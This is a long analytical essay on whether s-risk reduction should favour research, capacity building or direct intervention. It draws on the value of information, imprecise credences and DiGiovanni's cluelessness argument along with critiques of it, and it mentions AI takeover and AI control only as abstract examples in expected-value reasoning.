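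Option value varies in size from case to case, and there are few measurements of it. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. They also found that this mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right, such as how much to count benefits to the rest of the world. If s-risks are similar, a better estimate of the stakes could matter more than the precise timing of action.

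### Information that is really free

Information is free in Good's sense if getting it doesn't change the available choices or the value of their outcomes. Information can fail this test even if it costs no money. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is choosing between going for a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express*, and a friend offers to tell them who the murderer is. Accepting the offer would spoil the book, which lowers the value of reading it.

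Research on s-risks always uses resources, above all the time of the few people who do it. It can still be worth doing, as the 70 percent study was even after subtracting 1 for the resources it used, but this no longer follows from the theorem alone. Researchers can also change what they are studying. A small group that reads, builds models and argues in private hardly affects the value of any later intervention. But to learn how the public will react to talk of astronomical suffering, a movement has to talk to the public, and if people respond with ridicule, it can't make a better first impression later.

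### When other people act on the findings

In the table, acting after a favourable result has the same value whether or not anyone ran the study. This stops being true if outsiders learn the result and respond. If publication creates a one in ten chance that someone uses the finding to cause ten units of suffering, the expected harm is one unit, which eliminates the study's net gain. If others use the finding to prevent suffering, publication increases the gain. Good's theorem doesn't apply to either case, because it covers one decision-maker facing a world that doesn't react.

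The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that information can be worthless or harmful to a community even when nobody misuses it. He imagines a community of identical people who live on corn. Next year each will harvest 200 units in one state of the world and 80 in the other, and they can trade claims to corn in either state. One person who secretly learns that the good year is coming can trade their claims to corn in the bad year, which only they know to be worthless, for more corn in the good year, and so raise their consumption from 200 units to about 333. If everybody learns the news before trading, prices adjust and each person eats their own 200 units, so the community as a whole gains nothing from the information.

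Learning first can leave people worse off when they own different things and dislike risk. Suppose one farmer's land yields ten sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a neighbour's land does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the two can agree to share and both be sure of five sacks. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who is about to have ten sacks has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concludes that such a community would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until trading is over.

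Research could also undermine the compromises Tomasik relies on. Groups that don't know whose values will shape the future have a reason to agree now that the winners will make concessions to the losers. If research showed who was going to win, the likely winners would no longer have that reason. A suffering-focused minority would probably be on the losing side, so it might do well not to sponsor such research.

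The parallel has limits. Hirshleifer's communities gain nothing from a public forecast because their members can respond only by trading. When he lets people choose what to invest in, a public forecast does help, since everyone can invest for the year that is actually coming. Most research on s-risks aims at this kind of benefit. Findings about how to make AI systems less prone to conflict would change what people build rather than merely redistribute what they have.

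He also gives a reason to distrust enthusiasm for research among people who disagree. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each feel sure of winning, and each expects to gain $90 by betting, they may pay for the race together. Funders with opposed views on whether space settlement is good could likewise finance research because each expects it to prove them right. Their willingness to pay would then be poor evidence of what the research is worth.

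A small research group can keep a result secret, at least for a while, and so meet the condition that nobody else acts on it. But then it can use the result only in its own decisions, such as which researcher to fund or which project to drop. If the question is how AI companies should train their systems, the group has to tell the companies. Secrecy also keeps out critics who might have found mistakes, which makes the result less likely to be right. A public movement deliberately breaks the condition, since it exists to get others to act. Its supporters have to argue that the good responses will outweigh the bad ones, which is an empirical claim that Good's theorem does not support.

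### Who makes the later choice

Good's proof also assumes that whoever sees the result will choose the act that is best given that result, as judged by the person who decided to look. The classic example of this assumption failing is Odysseus, whom Bradley and Steele use to explain how people should plan around their own later choices. He wants to hear the sirens but knows that their song will make him jump overboard, so he treats his later self as someone he can't control and has his crew tie him to the mast.

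Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument for gathering free information assumes people are certain they will revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory. Someone who is unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. People who have seen motivated reasoning, in themselves or in others, have reason to be unsure.

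In the study example, the later choice can go wrong in two ways, and the second is much worse. First, the group might act whatever the result, perhaps because it has hired staff and made promises in the meantime. Acting regardless is worth 0, so the group loses only what it spent on the study, much as it does when the chance to act disappears. If this happens with probability *m*, the net value is 2(1 − *m*) − 1, so the study is worth doing only if *m* is below 0.5. Second, the people in charge might by then want the opposite of what the founders wanted. They would act after an unfavourable result, which makes the outcome −2 by the founders' standards. If this happens with probability *d*, the net value is 2(1 − *d*) − 2*d* − 1, or 1 − 4*d*, so a one in four chance of opposed successors cancels the gain.

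Opposition that complete is unlikely. More realistically, successors might give suffering somewhat less weight than the founders did, and would then misuse only some results. Still, the calculation shows why it matters who inherits the capacity. Three people who share a view of ethics and expect to decide within two years come close to meeting the condition. A movement that recruits widely and plans for a century passes its findings to people its founders will never meet, so leaving hard questions to successors relies most on the assumption that is hardest to check.

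### Credences without a single number

The proof assumes that every entry in the table is a number. For someone with imprecise credences, an entry may be a range, and then free information can leave them worse placed to choose. Bradley and Steele give an example in which two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

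Before you know which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 0.5, because the two urns' proportions of black marbles, though unknown, average to one half. The bet is worth 1, so you should take it. Someone then offers to tell you, for free, which urn it is. Whichever they name, you have no idea how many of its marbles are black, so your credence in black widens from 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, which philosophers call dilation. The value of the bet widens with it, from 1 to anywhere between −1 and 3.

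A policy on AI could have the same structure. A group might judge that a treaty would do good on average across two possible futures, one in which a single company leads and one in which many compete, but have no idea which future the treaty would help and which it would harm. If the group then learned which future was coming, it would be less able to judge the treaty than before.

How a person should respond to dilation depends on their rule for choosing between ranges. A cautious rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. Someone who follows it would bet without learning the urn, and expect 1. They know that if they learn the urn, they will refuse the bet, because its worst case is then −1, and end up with 0. So they would pay up to 1 to stay ignorant. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described a similar case in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). In *When Ignorance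 Is Bliss* (2004), Grünwald and Halpern argue that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information, because this avoids dilation.

Bradley and Steele think it counts against a rule if it requires people to pay to avoid free information. They prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if another beats it on every probability in the range. They prove that this rule always permits taking free information. But it also sometimes permits refusing it, or even paying to avoid it, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better.

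They explain the trouble by comparing a person with imprecise credences to a committee. Mrs. Black is certain that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and Mr. White is certain that the second does. If Mrs. Black could decide alone, she would want to know which urn it was, since she would bet on the first and refuse on the second, for an average of 1.5. Mr. White would also want to know, since he would do the reverse. But they must decide together, and after the announcement they will disagree. By Mrs. Black's estimate, the committee's later choices could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5, compared with a sure 1 if they bet without knowing. Good's theorem therefore applies to each member separately but fails for the two together.

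The committee could avoid the loss by binding itself to bet no matter which urn comes up. A small group can do something like this by writing down, before a study starts, how it will act on each possible result. This is harder for a movement because no one can make such a promise for all its members.

Committing to a plan still leaves open whether the study is worth its cost. Suppose again that the action is worth +10 or −10, and let *p* be the group's probability for the claim. If the group acts only on a favourable result, the study is worth 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 10(*p* − 0.3), which gives the earlier figure of 2 when *p* is 0.5. If the group's credences run from 0.3 to 0.7, the value runs from 0 to 4, so the group loses nothing by running a free study. If the study costs 1, its net value runs from −1 at *p* = 0.3 to +3 at *p* = 0.7, so the group can't tell whether the study is better than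 doing nothing. It also can't tell whether the study is better than acting at once, because the difference runs from +3 at *p* = 0.3 to −1 at *p* = 0.7. The group therefore can't tell whether to pay for the research, just as it couldn't tell whether to act.

Research is clearly worthwhile only for people whose range is narrower. With credences between 0.45 and 0.55, doing the study first beats both doing nothing and acting at once by at least 0.5, whichever probability in the range one uses. With credences between 0.2 and 0.8, acting could be worth anything from about −2.6 to +8.1 even after a favourable result, so the study doesn't settle whether to act. In general, a study that is right 70 percent of the time can settle whether acting is better than doing nothing only for someone whose credences lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A wider range calls for a more accurate study.

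The study's accuracy is also uncertain. For a group that starts at exactly 0.5, a study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 1, just enough to cover its cost. If the group knows only that the accuracy is between 55 and 80 percent, the net value could be anywhere from −0.5 to +2. Researchers get no feedback on forecasts about the far future, so they can't work out the accuracy from a track record, and an honest estimate may be a wide range.

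## The case that capacity building is not robust either

In the study example, the group was unsure of a probability and of how accurate its research would be. A group that saves money or trains researchers also doesn't yet know which actions these resources will support. DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgment covers capacity building as well as direct interventions.

### Greaves and Mogensen on cluelessness

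Philosophers call people clueless when they can't tell which of two actions has better consequences overall. Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone who helps a stranger across the road slightly changes the traffic, and so perhaps which children people conceive that evening and what those children go on to do. We have no more reason to expect these remote effects to be good than bad, so Greaves thinks we can treat them as cancelling out. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, preventing malaria also changes the size of a population, which may help or hurt economic development.

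In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity saves lives, but it may also slightly raise or lower the probability of human extinction. For an altruist with imprecise credences, it will do more good than Make-A-Wish on some probabilities in their range and less on others. Mogensen applies the maximality rule, which Bradley and Steele prefer. This rule ranks one option above another only if it does better on every probability in the range, so the altruist need not prefer the malaria charity.

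### What unawareness adds

The effects in these examples are hard to weigh, but we can at least describe them. DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness. Some possibilities have never occurred to us, and we conceive of others only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers many different futures, including one in which the AI fills space with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans a hundredth of the reachable universe.

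An ordinary expected value requires a complete list of outcomes with a definite value for each, and under unawareness we have neither. DiGiovanni therefore extends it to what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. We start with the hypotheses we have thought of and add a catch-all for every future they don't cover. We then split each hypothesis into more specific scenarios, assign each a value, and consider every reasonable way of spreading probability over them. The result is a set of ordinary expected values, one for each way of spreading the probability.

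For example, suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the future in which humans keep a share is worth 10. If every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is reasonable for the paperclip future, the expected value of an AI takeover ranges from 2 to 8. A strategy sure to bring 5 is then neither better nor worse than one that leads to a takeover. DiGiovanni, like Mogensen, compares options by a version of the maximality rule. He thinks choosing the middle of the range would bring back the arbitrary precision that the range avoids.

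### Why the ranges are so wide

Everyday decisions also involve ranges, but these are usually too narrow to affect the choice. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think the ranges are much wider when the question is what is best for everyone.

One reason concerns the catch-all, meaning the consequences that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a supporter of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds realises that it could make people sympathise with misaligned AIs and so help those AIs take power. The supporter should become more pessimistic about the campaign, but it is unclear how much more pessimistic they should be about the catch-all. That depends on how people come to think of hypotheses. A taste for action may make them notice reasons to intervene, while self-interest or a fear of taking risks may make them notice reasons not to. Their reading, their friends and the founders of their community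 also influence what occurs to them. The considerations they know are therefore a biased sample, and they can't tell the direction of the overall bias.

Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, replied that if we have information about our biases, we can correct for them and act on the better estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous. This is different from having no information, which might justify assuming that the unknown effects cancel out.

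The other reason is that even the futures we have thought of are grouped into categories too coarse to evaluate. Dividing them more finely helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether people can recognise sentience in machines, already produce 1,024 categories. In one of these, it is hard to tell which AIs can suffer, most people want tight control over AIs, and misaligned AIs cooperate more with those who treat them well. The campaign might then prevent an atrocity and improve cooperation, but it might also weaken the controls that keep dangerous systems in check, and we can't tell from the description which effect is larger.

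### A small chance of something much worse

To show how this affects a real intervention, DiGiovanni considers three futures that a lock-in could produce. In the rogue future, AIs that have taken power from humans fix their values permanently and then settle space. In the benevolent future, relatively benevolent humans do this, and in the malevolent future, relatively malevolent humans do. A catch-all category covers everything else. He then estimates the effects of work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He estimates that this work changes the probability of the rogue future by somewhere between −2 and +1 percentage points. He says that he made these numbers up, but that we have no grounds for narrower ranges.

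A simpler example removes most of this uncertainty and still has no clear answer. Suppose we know that an action moves 10 percent of the total probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one, and 1 percent from the rogue future to the malevolent one. Suppose we also know that the benevolent future is better than the rogue one and the rogue one better than the malevolent one. If *B*, *R* and *M* are their values, the action changes the expected value by

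0.10(*B* − *R*) + 0.01(*M* − *R*).

If the benevolent future is 1 unit better than the rogue one and the malevolent future is 5 units worse, the expected change is 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.05, and the action is good. If the malevolent future is 20 units worse, the expected change is 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.10, and the action is bad. The sign changes at 10 units. Someone who can only say that the malevolent future is between 5 and 20 units worse can't tell whether to act, even though the action is ten times as likely to improve the outcome as to worsen it.

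This example may especially trouble people who put s-risks first, because a future run by malevolent people seems likely to involve deliberate cruelty on a huge scale. If they think that future is 200 units worse than the rogue one, the action is good only if it moves less than 0.05 percent of the probability to it. If every value they consider reasonable puts the malevolent future more than 10 units below the rogue one, the action is clearly harmful rather than indeterminate.

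### Why he rejects betting on what looks best

DiGiovanni rejects the argument that we have nothing to lose by trying. According to that argument, if our ignorance is hopeless, no action is better than any other, so we may as well assume it isn't hopeless and do whatever then looks best. DiGiovanni thinks this would work only if hopeless ignorance made the expected difference between two actions zero, but on his account the difference has no definite sign.

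Suppose someone gives 10 percent credence to a view on which capacity building is 2 units better than doing nothing, and 90 percent to a view on which the difference could be anything from −4 to +4. The overall expected difference then ranges from −3.4 to +3.8. If the second view instead put the difference at exactly zero, the overall expected difference would be +0.2, and capacity building would be a sensible bet.

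DiGiovanni also rejects Christiano's preference for plans with simple arguments behind them, though he agrees that an effect is less likely the more steps it takes to predict. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of one obvious effect, worth 1 unit of good, and a hundred more complicated effects, each with a 10 percent chance of doing 1 unit of good or harm. If most of the complicated effects are bad, their combined expected value could approach −10. To ignore them, we would need to know either that they roughly balance or that their total probability is small. DiGiovanni thinks unawareness gives us reason to doubt both.

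### Handing the choice to a successor

Capacity building seems to offer a way out, because the people who make the eventual choice will be aware of more than we are. DiGiovanni puts the idea formally. Let *s* be what we do now and *s′* what a successor does later as a result. Our beliefs are *p*, and the successor's better-informed beliefs are *p′*. For any beliefs *p* that we consider reasonable, the value of our action is then

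EVₚ(*s*) = Eₚ[EVₚ′(*s′*)].

The inner term, EVₚ′(*s′*), is the expected value of the successor's action, judged by our values and the successor's beliefs. We don't know what the successor will do, so the outer expectation averages over the possibilities using our own beliefs. Capacity building should score well because it gives successors more knowledge or more means. But we defer to successors only about facts, so if their values differ from ours, their actions can score badly by our values however much they know.

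The formula is useful only if we can estimate how our action changes what the successor does, and if this is the main way our action changes the world. DiGiovanni disputes both assumptions. He divides capacity building into high-footprint and low-footprint kinds, according to how much it is likely to change besides the successor's actions.

### High-footprint capacity building

The high-footprint group includes building movements, promoting values widely, gaining significant influence over the development or governance of advanced AI, and trying to make civilisation wiser. Most of the broad aims that Tomasik and Bostrom recommend belong to this group. Supporters of these aims expect the future to go better if more of its powerful people and AIs share their goals, and this seems to hold however the details turn out.

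DiGiovanni objects that the power of a set of values depends on several factors, and a gain in one may cause a larger loss in another. These factors are access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, how easily the ideas spread, bargaining leverage and the will to use it, the ability to lock values in, and protection from existential risk. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI may give liberal democratic values more power but also make the resulting AI more likely to be misaligned. Movements can also draw attention to dangerous technologies and attract people who want to build them.

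One possible defence is that stronger successors can repair whatever damage the movement does. DiGiovanni replies that they can't if the damage is irreversible by then, and may not want to if the movement has failed to pass on its values.

The s-risk field is tiny, which limits the side effects of building it but also limits the benefits, so the sign of the overall effect still depends on which are larger. Supporters of capacity building would have to show that the benefits are systematically larger, and appeals to the general usefulness of influence don't show this.

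### Low-footprint capacity building

People can also build capacity while changing little else, by saving money, doing research and sharing it selectively, or making contact with a few influential people with very similar priorities. The argument for these activities is that if your future self has more resources and information, and everything else stays the same, they will choose better than you can now.

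DiGiovanni accepts that capacity building could help successors discover or carry out interventions that are good by their own standards, and that the chance of this isn't negligible. But he doubts that everything else would stay the same. Someone who sets money aside may inspire others to save money they would otherwise have spent on something urgent that would have done a lot of good. Someone who spends their free time looking for robust interventions instead of reflecting on virtue ethics may become preoccupied with certain strategies and try one that is worse than what they would otherwise have done.

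Suppose successors have a 20 percent chance of preventing ten units of suffering, and saving raises that chance to 30 percent, an expected gain of 1 unit. If saving also leads others to give up an urgent intervention worth anywhere from −2 to +4, its net value lies between −3 and +3. If the urgent intervention would in fact have done good, losing it counts against saving, even if nobody could have justified the intervention in advance.

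DiGiovanni expects readers to find such examples petty. With these numbers, they would be right if the side effect were improbable. If there were only a 1 percent chance that others gave up the intervention, saving would be worth between 0.96 and 1.02, which is positive throughout. The objection therefore depends on side effects being about as important as the benefit. DiGiovanni thinks they may well be, because a small act can slightly change the probability of a lock-in, which would have enormous consequences. But the intended benefit also comes largely from a small change in the probability of something enormous, so the two are hard to compare, and he hasn't shown that the side effects are larger.

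### Replies that would restore every intervention

DiGiovanni published a summary of his argument in June 2026, with a table of objections and his answers. In August the EA Forum held a week of debate, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), around an essay competition. The funder Macroscopic said that arguments from it could in principle affect how it spends its money, according to Tremlett's *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* (2026). The competition drew 76 entries, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). The judges gave prizes to three but withheld an extra award of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't changed their minds significantly. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni's argument draws on, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument survived.

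Many critics say we can't avoid acting on a best guess. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, points out that we always have to do something, and that delaying a decision or gathering information is also a bet. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option. Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that precise guesses lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni replies that to call decisions about the far future better on average, we already need a precise distribution over the problems we might face, which is the point in dispute.

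Another argument, from Johan Gustafsson, is that people who refuse to compare options can lose money for nothing. Suppose Ada can't rank a research fund against an intervention. She has a stake in the fund plus a dollar, and swaps both for the intervention because neither option seems better. She then swaps the intervention for her original stake without the dollar, for the same reason, and ends up a dollar poorer. DiGiovanni objects that this assumes she should ignore her earlier choices at each stage. If she may take them into account, she can refuse the second swap because she once had both the stake and the dollar.

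He defends ranges at greater length in *Should you go with your best guess?*, while granting that accepting them doesn't by itself require large changes in priorities. One still has to show that the ranges are wide enough to matter, and critics have a better case on this point. Lewis argues that intuitions about what does the most good are probably slightly better than chance, as they are in hard geopolitical forecasts. DiGiovanni answers that forecasters can check their record on geopolitics but not on the far future, where the same intuitions may reflect biases instead. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* likens the debate to arguments with radical sceptics, who doubt that the external world exists. If we had to give up every belief that we couldn't prove to them, we would have hardly any left. The comparison is a fair warning against demanding proof, but DiGiovanni asks only that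 the balance of reasons favour one action.

If any of these replies succeeds, it defends every other intervention as well as capacity building. Changing how companies train AI and funding research would both have expected values again, and people would choose whichever had the higher one. Research would gain one extra advantage, since Good's theorem applies to single probabilities. DiGiovanni adds that people who trust best guesses should account for as many strange considerations as they can.

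In an argument that won first prize, Elliott Thornley accepts that a probability can be a range. Suppose the probability of some claim is between 0.3 and 0.7. One action brings 10 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, a second brings 10 if it is false and nothing otherwise, and a third brings 4 for certain. The third action doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability in the range, but neither of the others beats it across the whole range. However, tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two is worth 5 whatever the probability is, so we can reject the third. Thornley recommends avoiding actions like the third and choosing ones that are uniquely best on at least one reasonable probability. Clifton replies, in a response that Aldred and Tremlett print, that this is very thin support for an action, since it may look terrible on other probabilities.

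Thornley's rule doesn't favour capacity building as such, and it could even count against cautious plans. For example, a group might play it safe by splitting its budget between research and two opposed interventions. If that plan isn't the best on any view the group considers reasonable, the rule excludes it.

### Where the line falls

DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare actions in everyday life, so there must be some point at which our understanding becomes too coarse to do so. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks where that point is, using a story about a train bound for a country whose inhabitants' preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. At the first station, the traveller refuses to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. At the next, the traveller stops a superintelligent AI that is trying to wipe out humanity. Later stations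 include persuading the United States government to take nuclear extinction risks more seriously. Passengers disagree about where the border is.

Each station adds ways for an action to backfire. For example, if an attack fails, the survivors may be better prepared for the next one, so preventing the first attack could raise the risk of extinction later. This possibility is negligible when the attacker is a superintelligent AI that would almost certainly succeed, but it matters much more when the attacker is a single government.

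DiGiovanni proposes that our understanding is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Buhler asks why this should be true of every real decision, but he doesn't name one where it isn't. Even if the boundary between adequate and too-coarse understanding is vague, every real decision could still fall clearly on the too-coarse side.

This reply would help some interventions much more than others. If the border lies further along the line than DiGiovanni thinks, the first real actions to avoid his argument will be those with a short and well-understood route to their goal. Buhler places "untargeted" community building for nuclear risk and AI safety at the end of the line, so high-footprint capacity building would be among the last to avoid it. He does not say where saving money or doing private research would fall.

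### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Bracketing means basing a decision on the consequences we can assess and setting the others aside. Clifton has suggested reasoning of this kind. A donation to a malaria charity saves lives soon, which is a reason to give. If we have no idea how its other effects compare with those of the alternative, they provide no reason either way, so on balance we should give. We can reason this way without assuming that the other effects cancel out or making any other claim about their total.

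The result depends on how one groups the effects. DiGiovanni points out that we could just as well be confident that the donation makes some future with an astronomical number of happy lives less likely, because it might raise the risk of extinction. If we set everything else aside, the same reasoning would tell us not to give. Similarly, a supporter of capacity building could count the knowledge that successors gain and set aside all the side effects, but an opponent could count one of the side effects and set aside the knowledge.

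Some defenders try to fix the grouping by starting from individuals. Suppose an action takes 1 unit from Ann and either gives Boris 7 units and takes 5 from Clara or does the reverse, and we have no idea which. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately. Only the effect on Ann is clear, so it rejects the action. Top-down bracketing uses the largest group whose total is clear. Boris and Clara together gain 2 either way, so all three together gain 1, and the action is right. An essay by a writer called Impartial Partially, which shared second prize, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from particular people. DiGiovanni found this partly persuasive but doubts that either version will guide our choices, since even the malaria donation is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

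Even if bracketing gives guidance, it is unlikely to justify work on s-risks. As DiGiovanni says, it most naturally favours helping people and animals soon. Saving money to prevent the suffering of digital minds centuries from now gives no identifiable individual a clear benefit, so setting aside the uncertain effects may leave nothing to count.

### Replies that favour capacity building in particular

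Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule treats a comparison as completely open even if a thousand reasonable distributions favour an action and only one opposes it. He proposes degrees of justification instead. One example formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. An action worth between −3 and +5 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 4, so it is better than doing nothing to degree 0.25. For a range of −1 to +7, the degree is 0.75, and it exceeds 1 when the whole range is positive.

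The formula applies to any action, but Vinding thinks low-footprint capacity building does well by this kind of standard. Much of its value comes from letting us act on considerations we haven't thought of yet, so he believes unawareness counts in its favour. He also suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the worst one available, since the difference between them may be clear even if neither is clearly better than doing nothing.

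DiGiovanni replied in the comments that his core objection stands, because any capacity-building strategy probably has large unintended effects on lock-ins, and the ability to act on new considerations doesn't help if those effects dominate. Vinding accepts that the effects are probably large but thinks they only weaken the justification for capacity building. DiGiovanni doubts we can even say whether the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, and without knowing this we can't learn anything from the midpoint. Neither has estimated the ends of the range for an actual project.

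Clifton's more technical objection is that the formula's ranking of two actions can change when we add a background event that neither affects. Suppose that on four reasonable distributions, one action has the values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and another has 0, 0, 0 and −2. Their ranges are −1 to 1 and −2 to 0, so the formula ranks the first higher. Now add to both a background event with the values −1, −1, 1 and 1. The first action becomes 0, −2, 0 and 0, the second becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the formula ranks the second higher. Vinding replies that this may be an acceptable result, since the background changes what we should expect in total. But it is a serious drawback for someone comparing s-risk projects, because the ranking of two projects could then depend on distant parts of the universe that neither affects.

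A simpler reply also singles out learning. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that people with much more evidence and better models of the universe could compare some actions. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why we wouldn't then be justified in trying to reach that position. Agents with very different goals benefit from learning, saving resources and staying alive, and it is unclear why impartial altruists should be an exception. The essay concedes that information can widen a range and that learning is never entirely free. It proposes comparing learning with an activity that affects the outside world equally little, such as resting. This comparison helps the low-footprint case, because it removes most of the differences in side effects that DiGiovanni relies on. It doesn't help the case for building a movement, which has no such closely matched alternative.

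dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tries to get beyond such intuitions by simulating agents that act on best guesses and agents that treat some options as incomparable. In a setting of this kind, an agent can spend time exploring unfamiliar strategies and then use the best one it has found. Given enough time, this can beat staying with what it already knows. But the advantage depends on how many steps remain, and someone with a wide range of credences about that number may be unable to say whether the later gains will outweigh the harm that exploring could do. For s-risk research, the number of steps is the time left before a lock-in.

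## The case for acting on particular interventions now

Knowledge, trained people and money reduce s-risks only if someone uses them, and after a lock-in it may be too late to do so. People who want to act now on particular interventions agree that research is valuable but doubt that it can take priority for long. Research also rarely removes the doubt that made people hesitate, so a group that waits for certainty may never act.

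### What waiting for certainty costs

Suppose the group in the earlier example, which gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and can run studies that are right 70 percent of the time, won't decide until it is at least 95 percent sure one way or the other. Favourable and unfavourable results cancel out, so it needs four more of one than of the other, which makes it about 97 percent sure. If the studies are independent, this takes about nine of them on average. If each study takes a year and a lock-in is five years away, the group has only a one in four chance of being sure in time. If it instead acts after one favourable study, it can expect to prevent four units of suffering on balance, and it still has four years to do so.

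This reasoning works only for people who think acting has positive expected value. Someone who can't tell whether an intervention helps or harms can't tell whether missing the deadline for it is a loss. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh these harms against the benefits precisely enough to call such work good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. On that view, a deadline gives no reason to act, whether it is five years away or fifty.

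### How long capacity takes to pay back

Suppose a research organisation takes on four junior fellows, and training them uses two years of a senior researcher's time. One fellow stays in the field and does half as much useful work each year as the senior researcher would have done. That person needs four years to make up those two years, so the programme breaks even six years after it began. A new institute usually takes longer to break even, because it has to recruit staff, raise money and earn the trust of the people it wants to advise.

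A programme that began in late 2026 would therefore break even in late 2032, and forecasts made in 2026 fall on both sides of that date. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of roughly 60 percent that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. Anthropic has also warned that such recursive self-improvement may be closer than many people believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. OpenAI's date is a target, the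 institute's date concerns a broader ability than AI research, and none of these dates is a forecast of a lock-in, which might follow automated research by months or decades.

Someone who leans towards the fast forecasts might still fund the fellowships. If a lock-in came in late 2029, the fellow who stayed would have done half a year's worth of work, and the programme would have lost one and a half years. If it came in late 2050, the fellow would have done eleven years' worth, for a net gain of nine. With an 80 percent chance of the early date and a 20 percent chance of the late one, the expected gain is 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 years. But this assumes that a year of work is equally useful whenever it is done. Supporters of acting now can reply that if the lock-in is near, the few people who already understand s-risks have unusual influence, so a year of their time now is worth much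 more than a year of a successor's in the 2040s. If the senior researcher's two years are worth even a third more than later work, the programme loses slightly.

### Combining interventions whose harms offset each other

A group that can't tell whether either of two interventions does good on its own may still be able to tell that the two together do good. Michael St. Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, gives the example of campaigns that raise the price of fish or of chicken. Higher fish prices may lead people to eat more chicken, and higher chicken prices may lead them to eat more fish, but raising both prices can reduce consumption of both.

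An s-risk group might reason the same way about two interventions mentioned earlier. A campaign for the welfare of digital minds might weaken controls on dangerous AI systems, and work on AI control might lead companies to treat digital minds more harshly. The ranges below are invented.

| | Effect on the treatment of digital minds | Effect on the control of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare campaign | +3 to +6 | −2 to +1 |
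| Control work | −2 to 0 | +3 to +5 |
| Both | +1 to +6 | +1 to +6 |

Each intervention alone could make one column worse, but together they improve both columns even if every effect is at the bottom of its range. St. Jules gives a larger example with a health programme, work for farmed animals and work for wild animals. Each might do more harm than good on its own, but splitting a budget among them in the ratio 1:4:5 helps all three groups even in the worst case.

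A commenter called Nicolas pointed out that if we can add the columns together, we don't need the hedge, because the campaign alone is worth at least 3 − 2 = 1. More generally, if a combination is better than doing nothing in every column, at least one of its parts is better than doing nothing overall. St. Jules accepted this for his own example. The hedge still helps people who don't know how to weigh one column against the other, because doing both the campaign and the control work is good whatever the weights, while either alone could do harm under some weights. For example, the campaign's worst case is 3 − 10 = −7 if a unit of control matters five times as much as a unit of treatment, and the control work's worst case is −10 + 3 = −7 if treatment matters five times as much.

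Hedging can also work on a single scale if the two interventions succeed in opposite circumstances. St. Jules imagines two that are each worth between −1 and 2 in expectation but always add up to 1. For example, one might be worth 2 if a single company controls the most powerful AI and −1 if many companies share control, while the other is worth −1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A group that funds both gets 1 in either case. St. Jules concedes that such an exact offset is unrealistic, but wonders whether real pairs might at least always have a positive total.

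Doing both interventions is better than doing nothing here, but it isn't better than putting all the money into one. With the same money, the group could do twice as much of either intervention, with an expected value anywhere from −2 to 4 depending on the probability used. No probability makes the hedge better than both of these bets, so Thornley's rule, which favours actions that are uniquely best on some reasonable probability, would reject the hedge. St. Jules treats choosing a combination that is positive on every plausible view as a personal preference, not a requirement of rationality.

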